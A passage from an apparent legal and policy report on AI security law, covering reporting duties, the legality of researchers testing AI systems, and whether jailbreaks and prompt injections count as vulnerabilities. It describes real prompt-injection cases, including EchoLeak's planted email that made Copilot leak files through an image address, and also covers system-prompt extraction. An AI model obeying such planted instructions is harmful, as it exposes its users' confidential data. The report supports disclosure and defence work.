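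The regulation's definition of an information system is broad enough to include AI models, although the regulation does not mention them. In October 2024 the DFS sent firms a letter on AI risks, which explained how to apply Part 500 and imposed no new requirements. Much of the letter concerns criminals' use of AI, for example to imitate an executive's voice, but it also covers firms' own systems. The DFS expects risk assessments to consider the firm's use of AI, its vendors' use of AI and vulnerabilities in AI applications. It suggests monitoring for unusual queries that may be attempts to extract confidential data, and blocking staff from putting such data into public AI tools. Such a block is meant to prevent the kind of exposure described in CB Financial's filing.

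An insurer that uses an AI assistant to read claims should therefore include prompt injection in its risk assessment. It is less certain that the insurer must attack the assistant in its yearly penetration test, because Part 500 requires the test but, like NIS 2 and DORA, does not say that testing must include attacks on AI. Each year, a firm's highest-ranking executive and its chief information security officer must also sign a statement that the firm materially complied with Part 500 or explain where it did not, so they may have to answer personally for the choice of tests.

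Part 500 also requires firms to report certain incidents to the DFS within 72 hours of determining that they have occurred. These include incidents that are reasonably likely to cause material harm to a material part of the firm's operations, and those that the firm must report to another government body. Firms do not have to report a vulnerability found in the annual test, even a serious one.

### Security of AI-enabled medical devices

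Section 524B of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has applied since March 2023 to new applications to market "cyber devices". These are medical devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and have features that could be vulnerable to attack. A program that sorts X-rays by urgency will usually qualify if its maker needs authorisation from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The application must include:

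- a plan to monitor for and address vulnerabilities after the device goes on sale, including procedures for coordinated disclosure
- a list of the device's software components, including open-source ones

Section 524B also requires the maker to have processes that give reasonable assurance that the device is secure. The maker must issue patches on a regular schedule for known, unacceptable vulnerabilities, and as soon as possible for critical ones that could cause uncontrolled risks. This duty applies even if nobody has exploited the vulnerability. Section 524B is unusual in American law because it requires a maker to keep repairing its product.

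The section does not specify security tests, but the FDA's cybersecurity guidance recommends that applicants submit results from vulnerability and penetration testing. The FDA's January 2025 draft guidance on AI-enabled devices applies that approach to models. It lists threats such as data poisoning, model theft, evasion attacks and data leakage, and recommends that applicants explain how they have addressed them. An applicant that does not follow this guidance has to persuade the FDA by other means that the device is secure, and the FDA can withhold permission to sell it, so the recommendations have more practical force than most voluntary guidance on AI security.

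Medical-device makers may also have to report a flaw that nobody has exploited. Under a separate FDA rule, a maker that corrects a device to reduce a risk to health must generally report the correction within ten working days. In 2016 the agency said it would not enforce this requirement for certain cybersecurity flaws if nobody had died or suffered serious harm and the maker warned customers within 30 days, fixed the problem within 60, and took part in an information-sharing organisation.

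### CIRCIA, the unfinished federal reporting law

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in March 2022. It will require covered organisations to report substantial incidents to the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) within 72 hours of reasonably believing they have occurred, and ransom payments within 24 hours of making them. These duties depend on a final rule, and CISA missed the October 2025 deadline for issuing it. The agency sent the rule to the White House for review on 1 October 2026, and it was still pending on 10 November, according to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026). At that point, only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

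The text of the final rule is not public. The law firm Wiley's *Last Call for Public Comment on DHS Cyber Incident Reporting Rules* (2026) says it is unclear how far CISA has changed its proposal. The national cyber director said in September that officials had paid much attention to aligning the rule with existing requirements, according to Federal News Network's *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting* (2026). The proposal, CISA's *Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) Reporting Requirements* (2024), is therefore the best available guide to the details.

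The proposal covers organisations in 16 critical-infrastructure sectors, including energy, health care, finance and information technology, if they exceed the federal size limits for a small business. It also covers some organisations of any size, such as makers of moderate- and high-risk medical devices. *US: Critical Infrastructure Braces for New Cyber Reporting Rules* (Poireault, 2026) gives an estimated total of about 316,000 organisations.

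AI developers have no category of their own, but many would probably be covered. A large developer would likely count as an information-technology company above the size limit. A small one would be covered if it knowingly supplied software or services to the federal government, or if it sold software designed to run with elevated privileges or with direct access to computing resources. A coding agent that runs commands on its users' machines could meet that last condition.

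Whether an attack on an AI system counts would depend on its effects. CISA proposes that an incident be reportable if it leads to any one of four results:

- a substantial loss of confidentiality, integrity or availability in the organisation's systems
- a serious impact on the safety and resilience of its operations
- a disruption of its ability to do business or deliver goods and services
- unauthorised access to its systems or non-public information through a compromised cloud provider, another outside host of its data, or its supply chain

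For the first three effects, the attacker's technique doesn't matter, so prompt injection and data poisoning would be treated the same as ordinary malware. If poisoned data made a hospital's triage model overlook urgent cases, the hospital would probably have to report a serious impact on safety. Theft of a developer's secret weights would probably be a substantial loss of confidentiality. A single forwarded email might not be, since CISA would consider the type and volume of the data. A jailbreak that only produced forbidden text would normally have none of the four effects.

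The proposal is stricter about access through a supplier, because the loss need not be substantial. If an intruder compromised an AI vendor's cloud service and used it to read a covered hospital's files, the hospital would have to report. The vendor would have to report only if it was itself a covered organisation and suffered a substantial incident, although enough harm to its customers could disrupt its own business and so meet that test. CISA could therefore receive reports from hospitals that know little about the model before it hears from the company that built it.

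A test that the system's owner had authorised would not be reportable, even if it accidentally caused an outage. An attack that a filter stopped would not be reportable either. CISA acknowledges that some other reporting rules cover potential harm or the discovery of a vulnerability, but it reads CIRCIA as covering only incidents that have had one of the listed effects.

### A serious flaw that nobody has exploited

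Suppose a small American company sells an email assistant to law firms, and its own tester finds that the assistant is vulnerable to prompt injection. No data has leaked, so there is no breach to report. A listed company would have no incident to disclose under Item 1.05, and CIRCIA would not require a report even if its rule were in force. A New York insurer that used the assistant would have to address the flaw once it knew about it, but it might not find out unless its contract required the vendor to disclose it. An outside researcher who found the flaw would have no general duty to report it either, and anti-hacking or copyright law might deter them from looking. The frontier-AI statutes that California and New York passed in 2025 add duties for developers of the most capable models, but not for a small firm that builds on one.

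The vendor may share the information voluntarily. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 was designed to encourage this by legally protecting companies that share details of threats, including vulnerabilities, if they meet its conditions. Geller (2026) reported in November, in *AI threats create 'urgent' need to renew cybersecurity information-sharing law*, that infrastructure operators' associations had asked Congress to renew the Act for another ten years, citing threats from AI. Renewal would protect companies that choose to share information but would not require others to do so.

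The FTC could still argue that leaving customers exposed is unfair, because the Act covers practices that are "likely" to cause substantial injury. It tried this in 2017 against D-Link, a maker of routers and internet cameras, over flaws that included passwords built into the software. A federal judge dismissed the unfairness claim because the FTC had identified no consumer who had suffered harm, but let part of the case over D-Link's advertising continue. In the 2019 settlement, D-Link agreed to test its products for vulnerabilities before release, monitor them afterwards and accept reports from security researchers. The email assistant's vendor has no similar duties, and D-Link had them only because it had advertised its security, been sued and settled.

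## 2022 to 2026: when outsiders may legally test an AI system

Anti-hacking law, copyright law's ban on breaking digital locks, and the vendor's terms of service can all restrict an outsider who tests an AI system. In the United States, jailbreaking a chatbot through one's own account is probably not a federal crime, though the vendor may close the account. Reading other customers' data, or planting instructions for a stranger's AI agent, is much riskier. No federal statute specifically protects AI testers. They rely on a policy for federal prosecutors, the limits of older statutes, and companies' promises.

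### What "without authorization" means

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal anti-hacking statute. Gibson Dunn's *Supreme Court Narrows Scope Of Computer Fraud and Abuse Act* (2021) explains that it creates criminal and civil liability for anyone who intentionally accesses a computer "without authorization", or "exceeds authorized access", and thereby obtains information. The Act does not define "without authorization", and for years some prosecutors and companies argued that breaking a website's terms of use could by itself be a crime under the Act.

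The Supreme Court rejected a broad reading of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in June 2021. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had looked up a licence plate for money in a database he was allowed to use only for police work. The Court held by six votes to three that he had not exceeded his authorized access. Under the holding, as reported in SCOTUSblog's *Van Buren v. United States*, a person does that by obtaining information from areas of the computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files, folders or databases. Project DisCo's *So, the Supreme Court Preserves Security Research from the CFAA* notes that the majority called this test "a gates-up-or-down inquiry". If a person is allowed into an area of the computer, a bad motive for entering it does not make the access a crime under this provision.

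The Court did not settle what counts as a gate. In one footnote, which a Lawfare analysis examines, it suggests that the test might depend on authentication, such as a password. In another, it declines to decide whether a contract or written policy can also close a gate. That question matters for AI because vendors restrict testers mostly through terms of service and the model's own training, and neither is much like a password.

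### The Justice Department's policy and its limits

In May 2022 the Justice Department told federal prosecutors not to charge good-faith security research under the CFAA. Its announcement, *Department of Justice Announces New Policy for Charging Cases*, defines good-faith research as accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a security flaw, in a way designed to avoid harm, and using the results primarily to make that class of systems or its users safer. Looking for flaws to extort money from the owner does not qualify. The policy also says that breaking an access restriction in terms of service is not enough by itself for a federal charge. Prosecutors must consult the department's computer-crime section before charging anyone under the CFAA.

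The policy only instructs the department's own lawyers. It does not amend the CFAA, a later administration can withdraw it, and it doesn't bind state prosecutors, who have their own computer-crime laws. Mondaq's *DOJ Revises CFAA Charging Policy to Provide Clarity for Cybersecurity Research* points out that the policy also has no effect on civil claims. A company can generally sue under the CFAA if a violation cost it at least $5,000 within a year, including the cost of investigating it. A vendor that had two engineers spend a week investigating suspicious traffic could easily reach $5,000, but it would still have to prove that the access was unauthorized.

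It is also uncertain how much AI research the policy covers, because its definition refers to security flaws. A researcher who tests whether a recruiting model rejects older applicants is looking for a different kind of fault. HackerOne, which runs programmes for outsiders to report flaws, asked the department to explain how the policy applies to AI but had not received that guidance by January 2026. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, said that the policy "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research" (Johnson, 2026, *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*).

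### Jailbreaks, other people's data and deployed agents

A person who jailbreaks a chatbot through their own account has permission to send it prompts. The model's refusals are a barrier of sorts, but a jailbreak usually produces new text, not a file from a closed part of the vendor's computer. Under the reasoning in *Van Buren*, the access is probably authorized. The vendor has a somewhat better case if the tester extracts the system prompt, the hidden instructions that a company gives its chatbot, because it is stored text that the company meant to keep from users.

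The position changes if the vendor bans the tester. In Facebook v. Power Ventures (2016), a federal appeals court held that breaking terms of use does not by itself violate the CFAA, but continuing after the owner has expressly withdrawn permission can. A tester who opens a new account after a clear written ban therefore takes a much greater risk than one who only broke the terms.

The clearest violation is exploiting a bug to open another user's stored conversations. The Justice Department gives nearly the same example of a case it wants to pursue, in which someone with access to one email account knowingly reads other users' emails. A tester who stops at the first proof of the flaw and reports it might still qualify as acting in good faith. Opening two accounts and trying to read one from the other is safer because it demonstrates the same bug without reading a stranger's messages.

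Memorised training data is harder to classify. If a chatbot answers a question by giving someone's home address, the tester has obtained information about another person, but through the same text box that every customer uses, so it is difficult to identify a closed area that the tester entered. A court might find one if the vendor had installed a filter to block such answers and the tester deliberately bypassed it. The tester may also have duties under data-protection law for any personal data they keep.

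A tester may probe a deployed agent without ever logging in to anything, a situation *Van Buren* did not address. Suppose a researcher sends a crafted email to a stranger's AI assistant, and the assistant forwards the stranger's correspondence. The researcher could argue that anyone may send an email, and that the assistant had its owner's permission to open the inbox. A prosecutor would reply that the researcher used the assistant to get into an inbox that was closed to them. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, since a burglar who tricks a caretaker into fetching the contents of a safe has still gained access to the safe.

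A separate part of the CFAA may apply even if the researcher obtains no information. It covers anyone who knowingly transmits a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causes damage without authorization, and "damage" includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data. An email that made an agent delete files would fit that description well. Tests on an agent in the researcher's own inbox avoid most of these problems, although the vendor's permission also matters because the agent runs on its computers. An employer can let a researcher attack its staff's assistant, but it cannot give permission on behalf of the company that hosts the assistant.

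### Copyright law and the refused exemption of 2024

Section 1201 of the US copyright statute, which Congress added through the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) of 1998, generally bans people from bypassing technical locks that control access to copyrighted works. Because software is a copyrighted work, the ban can apply to security researchers who break encryption or other locks to examine it, even if they don't copy or sell anything.

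Every three years, the Librarian of Congress can grant temporary exemptions from the ban on the recommendation of the Register of Copyrights, who heads the Copyright Office. Supporters of an exemption must show that the ban is harming, or is likely to harm, lawful uses of a class of works. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research on computer programs.

In 2023 Jonathan Weiss petitioned for an exemption to let researchers bypass access controls on generative AI platforms and study their biases. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Section 1201 NPRM Includes Petitions for New Exemptions* (2023) reports that the exemption would also have covered sharing the findings and methods. In Hacking Policy Council and Joint Academic Researchers' *Ex Parte Meeting Concerning Class 4* (2024), an industry group and several academics supported a broader exemption for research into AI "trustworthiness",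 which they did not limit to security or safety.

Supporters of the proposed exemption argued that the existing exemption for security research protects a researcher who looks for a way to steal data from a model, but may not protect one who looks for discrimination, inaccuracy or a tendency to produce sexual images of real people, even though the techniques can be identical. They also feared that the possibility of a lawsuit would deter researchers. The Justice Department wrote to the Copyright Office in favour of protecting AI research, and the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises on these exemptions, was willing to support one modelled on the security research exemption.

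The proposed exemption failed on the question of causation. Law360's *AI Researchers Lose Bid For DMCA Anti-Hacking Carveout* quotes the Register, Shira Perlmutter, as finding that the harms "arise from third-party control of online platforms" rather than from section 1201. An exemption from copyright law would not, for example, restore a researcher's account after a company closed it. Perlmutter thought legislators or another agency might be better placed to deal with the problem. The Librarian refused the exemption in October 2024. IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) cites an Office official as saying that the refusal was not a view on the research itself.

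The reasons for the refusal helped researchers more than the result suggests. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy, the Office concluded that three common techniques do not by themselves circumvent an access control under section 1201:

- using prompt injection or jailbreak prompts to get past a model's guardrails
- opening a new account after a ban or suspension
- getting around rate limits, which cap how many requests a user can send in a given time

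Harley Geiger, who co-wrote that analysis, had represented the Hacking Policy Council in the proceeding and had asked for this clarification, so he had an interest in presenting it as a victory. But the analysis also describes the clarification's limits. The Office did not create an exemption, and a researcher who breaks encryption for a purpose other than security probably still violates section 1201. A court could also read the statute differently. The clarification covers only copyright law, so opening a new account after a ban may be lawful under section 1201 and still be unauthorized access under the CFAA.

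The next round of exemptions will take effect in October 2027. The U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026) states that the Register intends to recommend renewing every current exemption except one on medical-device repair, which needs a full review. The exemption for good-faith security research, which appears in the Office's *Petitions to Renew Prior Exemptions* (2026), should therefore continue until 2030.

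Supporters of an AI exemption had no existing exemption to renew, so they had to file a new petition by 24 August 2026. The Office has sorted the petitions for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes, but it names only the one on repair in its overview, so it is unclear from the overview whether anyone filed a petition for AI. Supporters of the ten classes have until 7 December 2026 to submit their first evidence.

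### Terms of service and the call for a safe harbour

Most testers are more likely to lose their account than to be sued. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It found that the terms for popular systems prohibited much of the research that had exposed their flaws, including jailbreaks. The terms usually let the company close an account without giving a reason or allowing an appeal. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for enforcement decisions, and the review found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney.

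Longpre and colleagues knew of account suspensions by OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney during public-interest research. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the case they did describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist who was investigating whether its image generator reproduced copyrighted pictures. The suspensions came without warning or refund, and the artist soon lost hundreds of dollars in fees. Such cases show that researchers do risk suspension, but not how often it happens. The group also relied on informal discussions with colleagues, which it acknowledged left out anyone the risk had already deterred.

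Some of the companies had safe harbours, but these mostly covered traditional security problems such as unauthorised access to accounts. Meta and Anthropic also reserved "final and sole discretion" to decide whether a researcher had acted in good faith. This gives little assurance to a researcher about to publish results that would embarrass the company, since the company itself decides whether the safe harbour applies.

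Longpre and colleagues proposed two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue over good-faith research that followed established rules for disclosing vulnerabilities, and would not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would not suspend researchers' accounts for such work. Both would cover research into any behaviour that the company's usage policy prohibits, not just security flaws. To make the technical safe harbour workable, a company could let universities or non-profits approve researchers' accounts, or give suspended researchers a transparent appeal. More than 350 people signed an open letter in support, and Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* urged policymakers to make a safe harbour a top priority.

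Longpre and colleagues answer the objection that criminals would call themselves researchers by arguing that protection would depend on what a person did. Someone who asked a chatbot for help with a weapon could say, once caught, that they were testing its refusals, but they would then have to justify their conduct. The protection would not cover anyone who broke the law or ignored the disclosure rules.

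This works well for lawsuits, because a court has time to examine the whole record. It works less well for suspensions, because a company has to decide within hours whether to cut off an account that is producing dangerous material, and a researcher's prompts may look exactly like a criminal's. Approving researchers in advance would help the company tell them apart, but it would favour people with university posts, and the artist in the Midjourney case might not have been approved. A quick appeal to a human reviewer would be fairer to independent testers, though suspensions would still interrupt their work to some extent.

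OpenAI extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after reading a draft of the proposal, although the scope remained ambiguous. Johnson reports that by January 2026 Anthropic supported researchers' right to publish vulnerabilities and asked them to coordinate the timing. But its disclosure policy still defined good-faith research as testing information systems solely to find a reportable vulnerability, and allowed only the steps needed to prove that one exists. OpenAI chose members of its red-teaming network from applicants and commissioned their work, which for some was as little as five to ten hours a year. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI also covers outside evaluators' access, but only for the companies that sign it.

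Disclose.io's *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (2026) examined ten American state bills on frontier AI and found that none contained a safe harbour for security researchers who use AI in their work. One bill, in Michigan, would make large developers plan for cyberattacks "assisted by a foundation model". The bill would impose no duty on researchers, but a developer that had to prevent such attacks would have a reason to block anyone whose prompts resembled an attack, including a researcher checking a client's network for flaws.

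### HackerOne's standard promise

In January 2026 HackerOne published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard statement that its customers can adopt. It lists the proposal by Longpre and colleagues among the recommendations it followed. A company that adopts the statement recognises good-faith AI research as authorised activity. According to HackerOne, adopters also promise not to take legal action, to grant limited exemptions from restrictive terms of service, and to support researchers if third parties bring claims over authorised research.

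This is a voluntary contract term that a vendor sells as part of its service, and its legal effect comes from the companies that adopt it. The CFAA punishes access without authorization, so clear authorization from a system's owner removes the basis for most charges over access to that system. The term also covers unwanted behaviour that is not a security flaw in the usual sense, which the Justice Department's policy may not cover.

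But a company can give permission only for what it controls. Help Net Security's *HackerOne extends Safe Harbor protections to AI testing* notes that the safe harbour applies only to AI systems that the adopting company owns or controls. If the maker of an email assistant adopts it but rents the underlying model, the model's developer can still enforce its own terms and block the traffic. Customers whose emails leak during a test can still sue, and regulators can still act under data-protection law. A prosecutor could also argue that the researcher exceeded the permission. If a third party sues, the company's promised support might help the researcher, but it does not end the lawsuit.

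### Britain and the EU

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 gives testers less freedom. A person commits the basic offence by causing a computer to perform any function, intending to gain access they know is unauthorised. The attempt need not succeed, and the Act has no defence for good-faith research. Sending an email with instructions planted for an AI assistant could therefore be an offence even if the assistant did not follow them, provided the sender meant to get into the inbox and knew that nobody had allowed it.

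The sender could not safely assume that having an email account means consenting to any email. In *DPP v Lennon* (2006), a teenager had sent about five million emails to a former employer. The High Court held that a computer's owner implicitly consents to receive ordinary emails, but not emails sent to disrupt the system. The case concerned a different offence under the Act, but the same reasoning would probably apply to an email written to hijack an assistant.

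Researchers and security firms have campaigned for years for a statutory defence. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was considering one for people who find and report vulnerabilities, if they follow certain safeguards. This remains a proposal, so British testers still need permission. A defence limited to vulnerabilities might not cover someone who jailbreaks a chatbot to study its answers.

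EU law sets a minimum for what countries must punish and lets each decide how to protect researchers. A directive of 2013 requires them to criminalise intentional access to an information system without right, at least when the offender gets past a security measure and the case is not minor. NIS 2 only encourages governments to address researchers' exposure to prosecution. The results vary widely:

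- Belgium protects researchers by statute, even if the system's owner never agreed to a test. They must act without intent to harm, go no further than necessary, send a first report to the owner and the national cybersecurity authority within 24 hours and a full one within 72, and get the authority's agreement before they publish.
- Portugal added an exemption to its cybercrime law in December 2025. Researchers must report what they find immediately, may not profit beyond their normal pay, and must delete any data they obtained within ten days of the repair.
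- The Netherlands relies on guidance for prosecutors, who consider whether the researcher's actions were necessary and proportionate.
- Germany's justice ministry drafted an exemption in 2024, but the governing coalition collapsed before it could become law. Earlier that year a court in Jülich had fined a programmer €3,000 for opening a customer database with a password he found in a company's software, although he had reported the exposure.

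These exemptions fit conventional hacking better than attacks on models. Portugal's, for example, excludes phishing and other social engineering, which normally means deceiving a person. A prompt injection deceives a program, often through an email that looks like phishing, so a Portuguese court would have to decide whether the exclusion applies. Location also matters because a Belgian researcher may be testing an assistant that a California company runs on servers in Ireland. Belgium's promise not to prosecute would not bind prosecutors in Ireland or California.

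## 2023 to 2026: whether jailbreaks and prompt injections count as vulnerabilities

A researcher who finds a flaw in an AI system still has to convince the vendor that it is a vulnerability. Vendors generally accept a prompt injection that exposes another person's data or makes an agent act against its user. They generally reject a jailbreak that only produces forbidden text, though some pay for the most dangerous jailbreaks under separate programmes. The classification matters in law because a duty to fix or report "vulnerabilities" covers only flaws that meet the legal definition.

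### From private report to public record

In ordinary coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately. The vendor triages the report by reproducing the flaw and deciding whether it is a vulnerability and how urgent it is. The vendor then scores its severity, usually out of ten under the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), and prepares a fix. The flaw also gets an identifier from the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) Program, a voluntary international catalogue, so that everyone can refer to it by the same name. The vendor and researcher publish the details last, ideally once customers can install the fix.

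The CVE Program's *CVE Numbering Authority (CNA) Operational Rules* (2024) define a vulnerability as a weakness in a product that someone can exploit to harm confidentiality, integrity or availability, or as conditions that allow the violation of "an explicit or implicit security policy". Many large vendors assign identifiers to flaws in their own products, and the vendor normally decides first whether a flaw qualifies. If the flaw is already public and the vendor refuses or does not answer within 72 hours, a higher body in the Program must decide. Nobody may refuse an identifier solely because the product uses AI.

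### EchoLeak's route through the process

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, went through all these steps. Reddy and Gujral date its discovery to January 2025, when Aim Security built a working demonstration and reported it to Microsoft. The planted email was worded as a request to its human recipient, so Microsoft's filter for injected instructions missed it. When the recipient later asked Copilot a question, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal files and put confidential details into the web address of an image in its answer. The image loaded automatically through a trusted Microsoft service, which passed the details to the attacker.

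EchoLeak was clearly a vulnerability, because an outsider with no login could obtain files that only an employee was allowed to read, but its severity was harder to score. According to the public database GCVE (2025), Microsoft gave it 9.3, while NIST's National Vulnerability Database gave it 7.5. Both gave it 3.9 points for how easy the attack was. Microsoft rated the impact at 4.7, because it judged that the attacker could also alter some data and that the harm spread beyond the vulnerable component. CVSS multiplies the total by 1.08 when harm spreads in this way, which gives 9.3. NIST accepted neither judgement and rated the impact at 3.6, which gives 7.5.

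CVSS assumes that an analyst can tell where one component ends and the next begins, which is debatable for an assistant that combines a model, an inbox and a company's files. The version of CVSS used here also rates an attack's difficulty only as low or high, so the score cannot reflect how often a planted email works.

Microsoft reserved the identifier CVE-2025-32711 for EchoLeak in April 2025, repaired its servers in May and published the flaw on 11 June. A CVE record normally lists the affected versions so that customers can check theirs, but EchoLeak's has just a dash in that field and a tag for products available only as hosted services. In November 2026, a statistical forecast in the GCVE record still gave a 7% chance that someone would exploit EchoLeak within 30 days. Attackers might still try it, but the forecast is of almost no use to Copilot customers because Microsoft had repaired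 the servers eighteen months earlier.

Microsoft could have fixed the flaw without assigning it an identifier. Its initiative to publish cloud flaws that need no action from customers dates from June 2024, according to minutes of the CVE Board (2024), which oversees the Program. A company can still learn from such a record that its files were at risk, which it may need to know when it reviews its suppliers.

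### Where AI flaws fit badly

Some prompt injections fit the CVE format well. *Common Weakness Enumeration*, published by CIRCL, Luxembourg's computer-incident response centre, includes a record for a flaw in the software-development platform GitLab that let an attacker use prompt injection to read a private discussion. The record lists three ranges of affected versions, and customers could remove the flaw by installing version 17.6.5, 17.7.4 or 17.8.2. The security firm Expel also lists version numbers for flaws in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. In these cases the vendor could repair the software around the model and ship it to customers.

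AI flaws are harder to reproduce reliably. The security firm Tenable reports in *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename* that a file name containing instructions could hijack a coding assistant, but not on every attempt. A triage team that tries such an attack twice and sees nothing may wrongly close the report. The safety programme that OpenAI (2026) opened in March rewards a prompt injection only if it works at least 50% of the time. This gives the triage team a clear test, but the threshold is high for an attack that takes almost no effort to repeat. A planted email that worked one time in five would fail the test, yet an attacker who sent ten to the same assistant would have about an 89% chance of at least one success, assuming the attempts were independent.

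One attack can also work on models from several companies. In April 2025 the CERT Coordination Center, a disclosure body at Carnegie Mellon University, published a single note about two jailbreaks that affected several companies' chatbots. Under the CVE rules, products should get separate identifiers unless they share the vulnerable code. Rival models do not share weights, so one jailbreak could need an identifier for every model it works on.

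Fixing one flaw does not always prevent similar ones. *Trust No AI* (2024) describes an earlier Copilot flaw, which a researcher reported in February 2024 and Microsoft fixed that July. Like EchoLeak, it began with a planted email, but the victim had to click a link before any data leaked, whereas EchoLeak required no click. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26133* (2026) is an entry for another, later Copilot flaw, with a score of 7.1 and no known exploitation. Its one-sentence description is the same as EchoLeak's, so it does not show whether Microsoft's earlier fix was incomplete or someone had found a new attack path. The CVE rules allow, but do not require, a new identifier for the insecurity left by an incomplete fix.

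The catalogue of weakness types used in CVE records has had an entry for prompt injection since 2024, reproduced in CIRCL's *CWE 1427*. Microsoft filed EchoLeak under a general entry for injection attacks instead, so a search for the prompt injection entry would miss the best-known example.

### The Copilot reports that Microsoft rejected

Around the start of 2026 the researcher John Russell published four findings about Copilot. Microsoft had closed the cases because the findings "do not qualify as security vulnerabilities". According to the security blog HackingPassion, they included getting Copilot to reveal its system prompt, getting a forbidden type of file past the upload check by encoding it as text, and running commands inside Copilot's sandbox, an isolated area meant to contain them. The first is close to a jailbreak, since the user talks the model into producing text that its developer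 meant it to withhold.

According to the security firm TecnetOne, Microsoft's reasons were that the effects stayed within the user's own session and that nobody gained unauthorised access to data or privileges. Russell regarded any behaviour that lets users push an AI beyond its intended limits as a security concern.

HackingPassion wrote mainly about Reprompt, a Copilot attack that Microsoft patched about a week after Russell went public. After a victim clicked a link, the attacker's server kept sending Copilot instructions and could collect the victim's conversation history and details of recent files. Reprompt and Russell's first finding both worked because Copilot followed text it should have ignored. But Russell obtained Microsoft's instructions to Copilot, while Reprompt, like EchoLeak, gave an attacker a customer's data.

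### The argument for a security boundary

Microsoft's test is whether an attack crosses a security boundary, such as the one between two users' accounts. NVIDIA's *Why CVEs Belong in Frameworks and Apps, Not AI Models* defends a similar approach. It argues that a model that responds badly to a hostile prompt is still working as designed, and that the vulnerability lies in the application that exposed the model without adequate controls. It compares the model to a database under SQL injection, where the fault lies in the website that passed on the command. NVIDIA makes an exception if someone has deliberately poisoned a model's training data, because a CVE identifier may then help users find and replace that set of weights.

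This approach is persuasive on practical grounds. Security teams use CVE identifiers to decide what to repair, and they already have too many. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA* (2026) reports 48,171 new identifiers in 2025 and one forecast of about 70,000 for 2026. An entry stating that a chatbot can be jailbroken would add to the total without giving customers a fix to install. The CVE rules also advise against treating a way around a detection tool as a vulnerability unless the product explicitly claims to detect that pattern. Many jailbreaks amount to such a workaround, since they get a request past a filter or the model's training. Oddly, this rule means a specific jailbreak could count as a vulnerability if the vendor promises to block it, but not if the vendor promises nothing.

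NVIDIA's comparison with SQL injection is weaker, because databases have a reliable defence against injection and language models do not. Under the CVE rules, if there is a secure way to use a technology, each product that uses it insecurely gets its own identifier, and if there is none, a single identifier covers them all. NVIDIA's position therefore depends on developers being able to build safe applications around models that sometimes follow instructions from outsiders. This is possible for an assistant with few powers, but doubtful for one that reads both incoming mail and confidential files. The rules recommend separate identifiers in cases of doubt, which is roughly what vendors do now.

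### The argument for counting failed safeguards

Others would count any reproducible failure of a safeguard as a vulnerability. The CVE definition partly supports them because it includes violations of a security policy, and a developer that trains a model to refuse help with biological weapons has arguably adopted such a policy. Microsoft's test is whether harm spreads beyond the user's session. That test covers stolen email or a leaked customer calendar, but not a chatbot helping its user make a pathogen, even though the pathogen could harm people who never used the chatbot.

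Developers treat some jailbreaks as defects to find and fix. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) invited researchers to find one prompt that would make ChatGPT's agent answer ten biology and chemistry questions that its safeguards should block. Such a prompt is specific and testable, and the developer can retrain the model against it, so it resembles an ordinary vulnerability more than NVIDIA's argument suggests.

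It is hard to decide which failed refusals should count as vulnerabilities. Models also refuse to swear, imitate living artists and give legal advice, and few people would call a model insecure because a user got it to swear. If every failed refusal counted, a developer could avoid vulnerabilities of this kind by training its model to refuse nothing, and more careful developers would have many more of them. Severity thresholds could exclude the trivial cases, but CVSS doesn't provide suitable ones because it measures damage to systems and data.

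### A separate channel for AI flaws

A separate reporting channel avoids having to settle the meaning of "vulnerability" first. Longpre and colleagues, who proposed a safe harbour for researchers in 2024, made the fullest case for such a channel in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (2025), written with specialists in software security, law and policy. The paper defines a flaw as conditions or behaviours that allow the violation of an explicit or implicit policy on safety, security or other unwanted effects. This definition resembles the CVE one but goes well beyond security, so it covers jailbreaks and discriminatory answers as well as data leaks.

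Their first proposal is a standard flaw report. A researcher would identify the system and version, describe what happened and which policy it violated, and supply what the developer needs to reproduce it. This format suits AI better than a CVE record because it can include the prompts and evidence of how often they work. Researchers would also follow agreed rules of engagement. The second proposal is that developers accept reports on this wide range of flaws and legally protect those who send them. The third is a shared coordination centre that would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. If a jailbreak worked on four developers' models, for example, the researcher could report it once instead of finding four contacts and negotiating four publication dates.

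Shared disclosure would also mean that more people knew about a dangerous jailbreak before anyone had fixed it, and developers may not be able to fix it equally quickly, or at all. With ordinary software, those involved can usually wait for a patch before publishing. If a jailbreak has no complete fix, they would need another criterion for when to publish, such as each developer having reduced the jailbreak's success rate below an agreed level.

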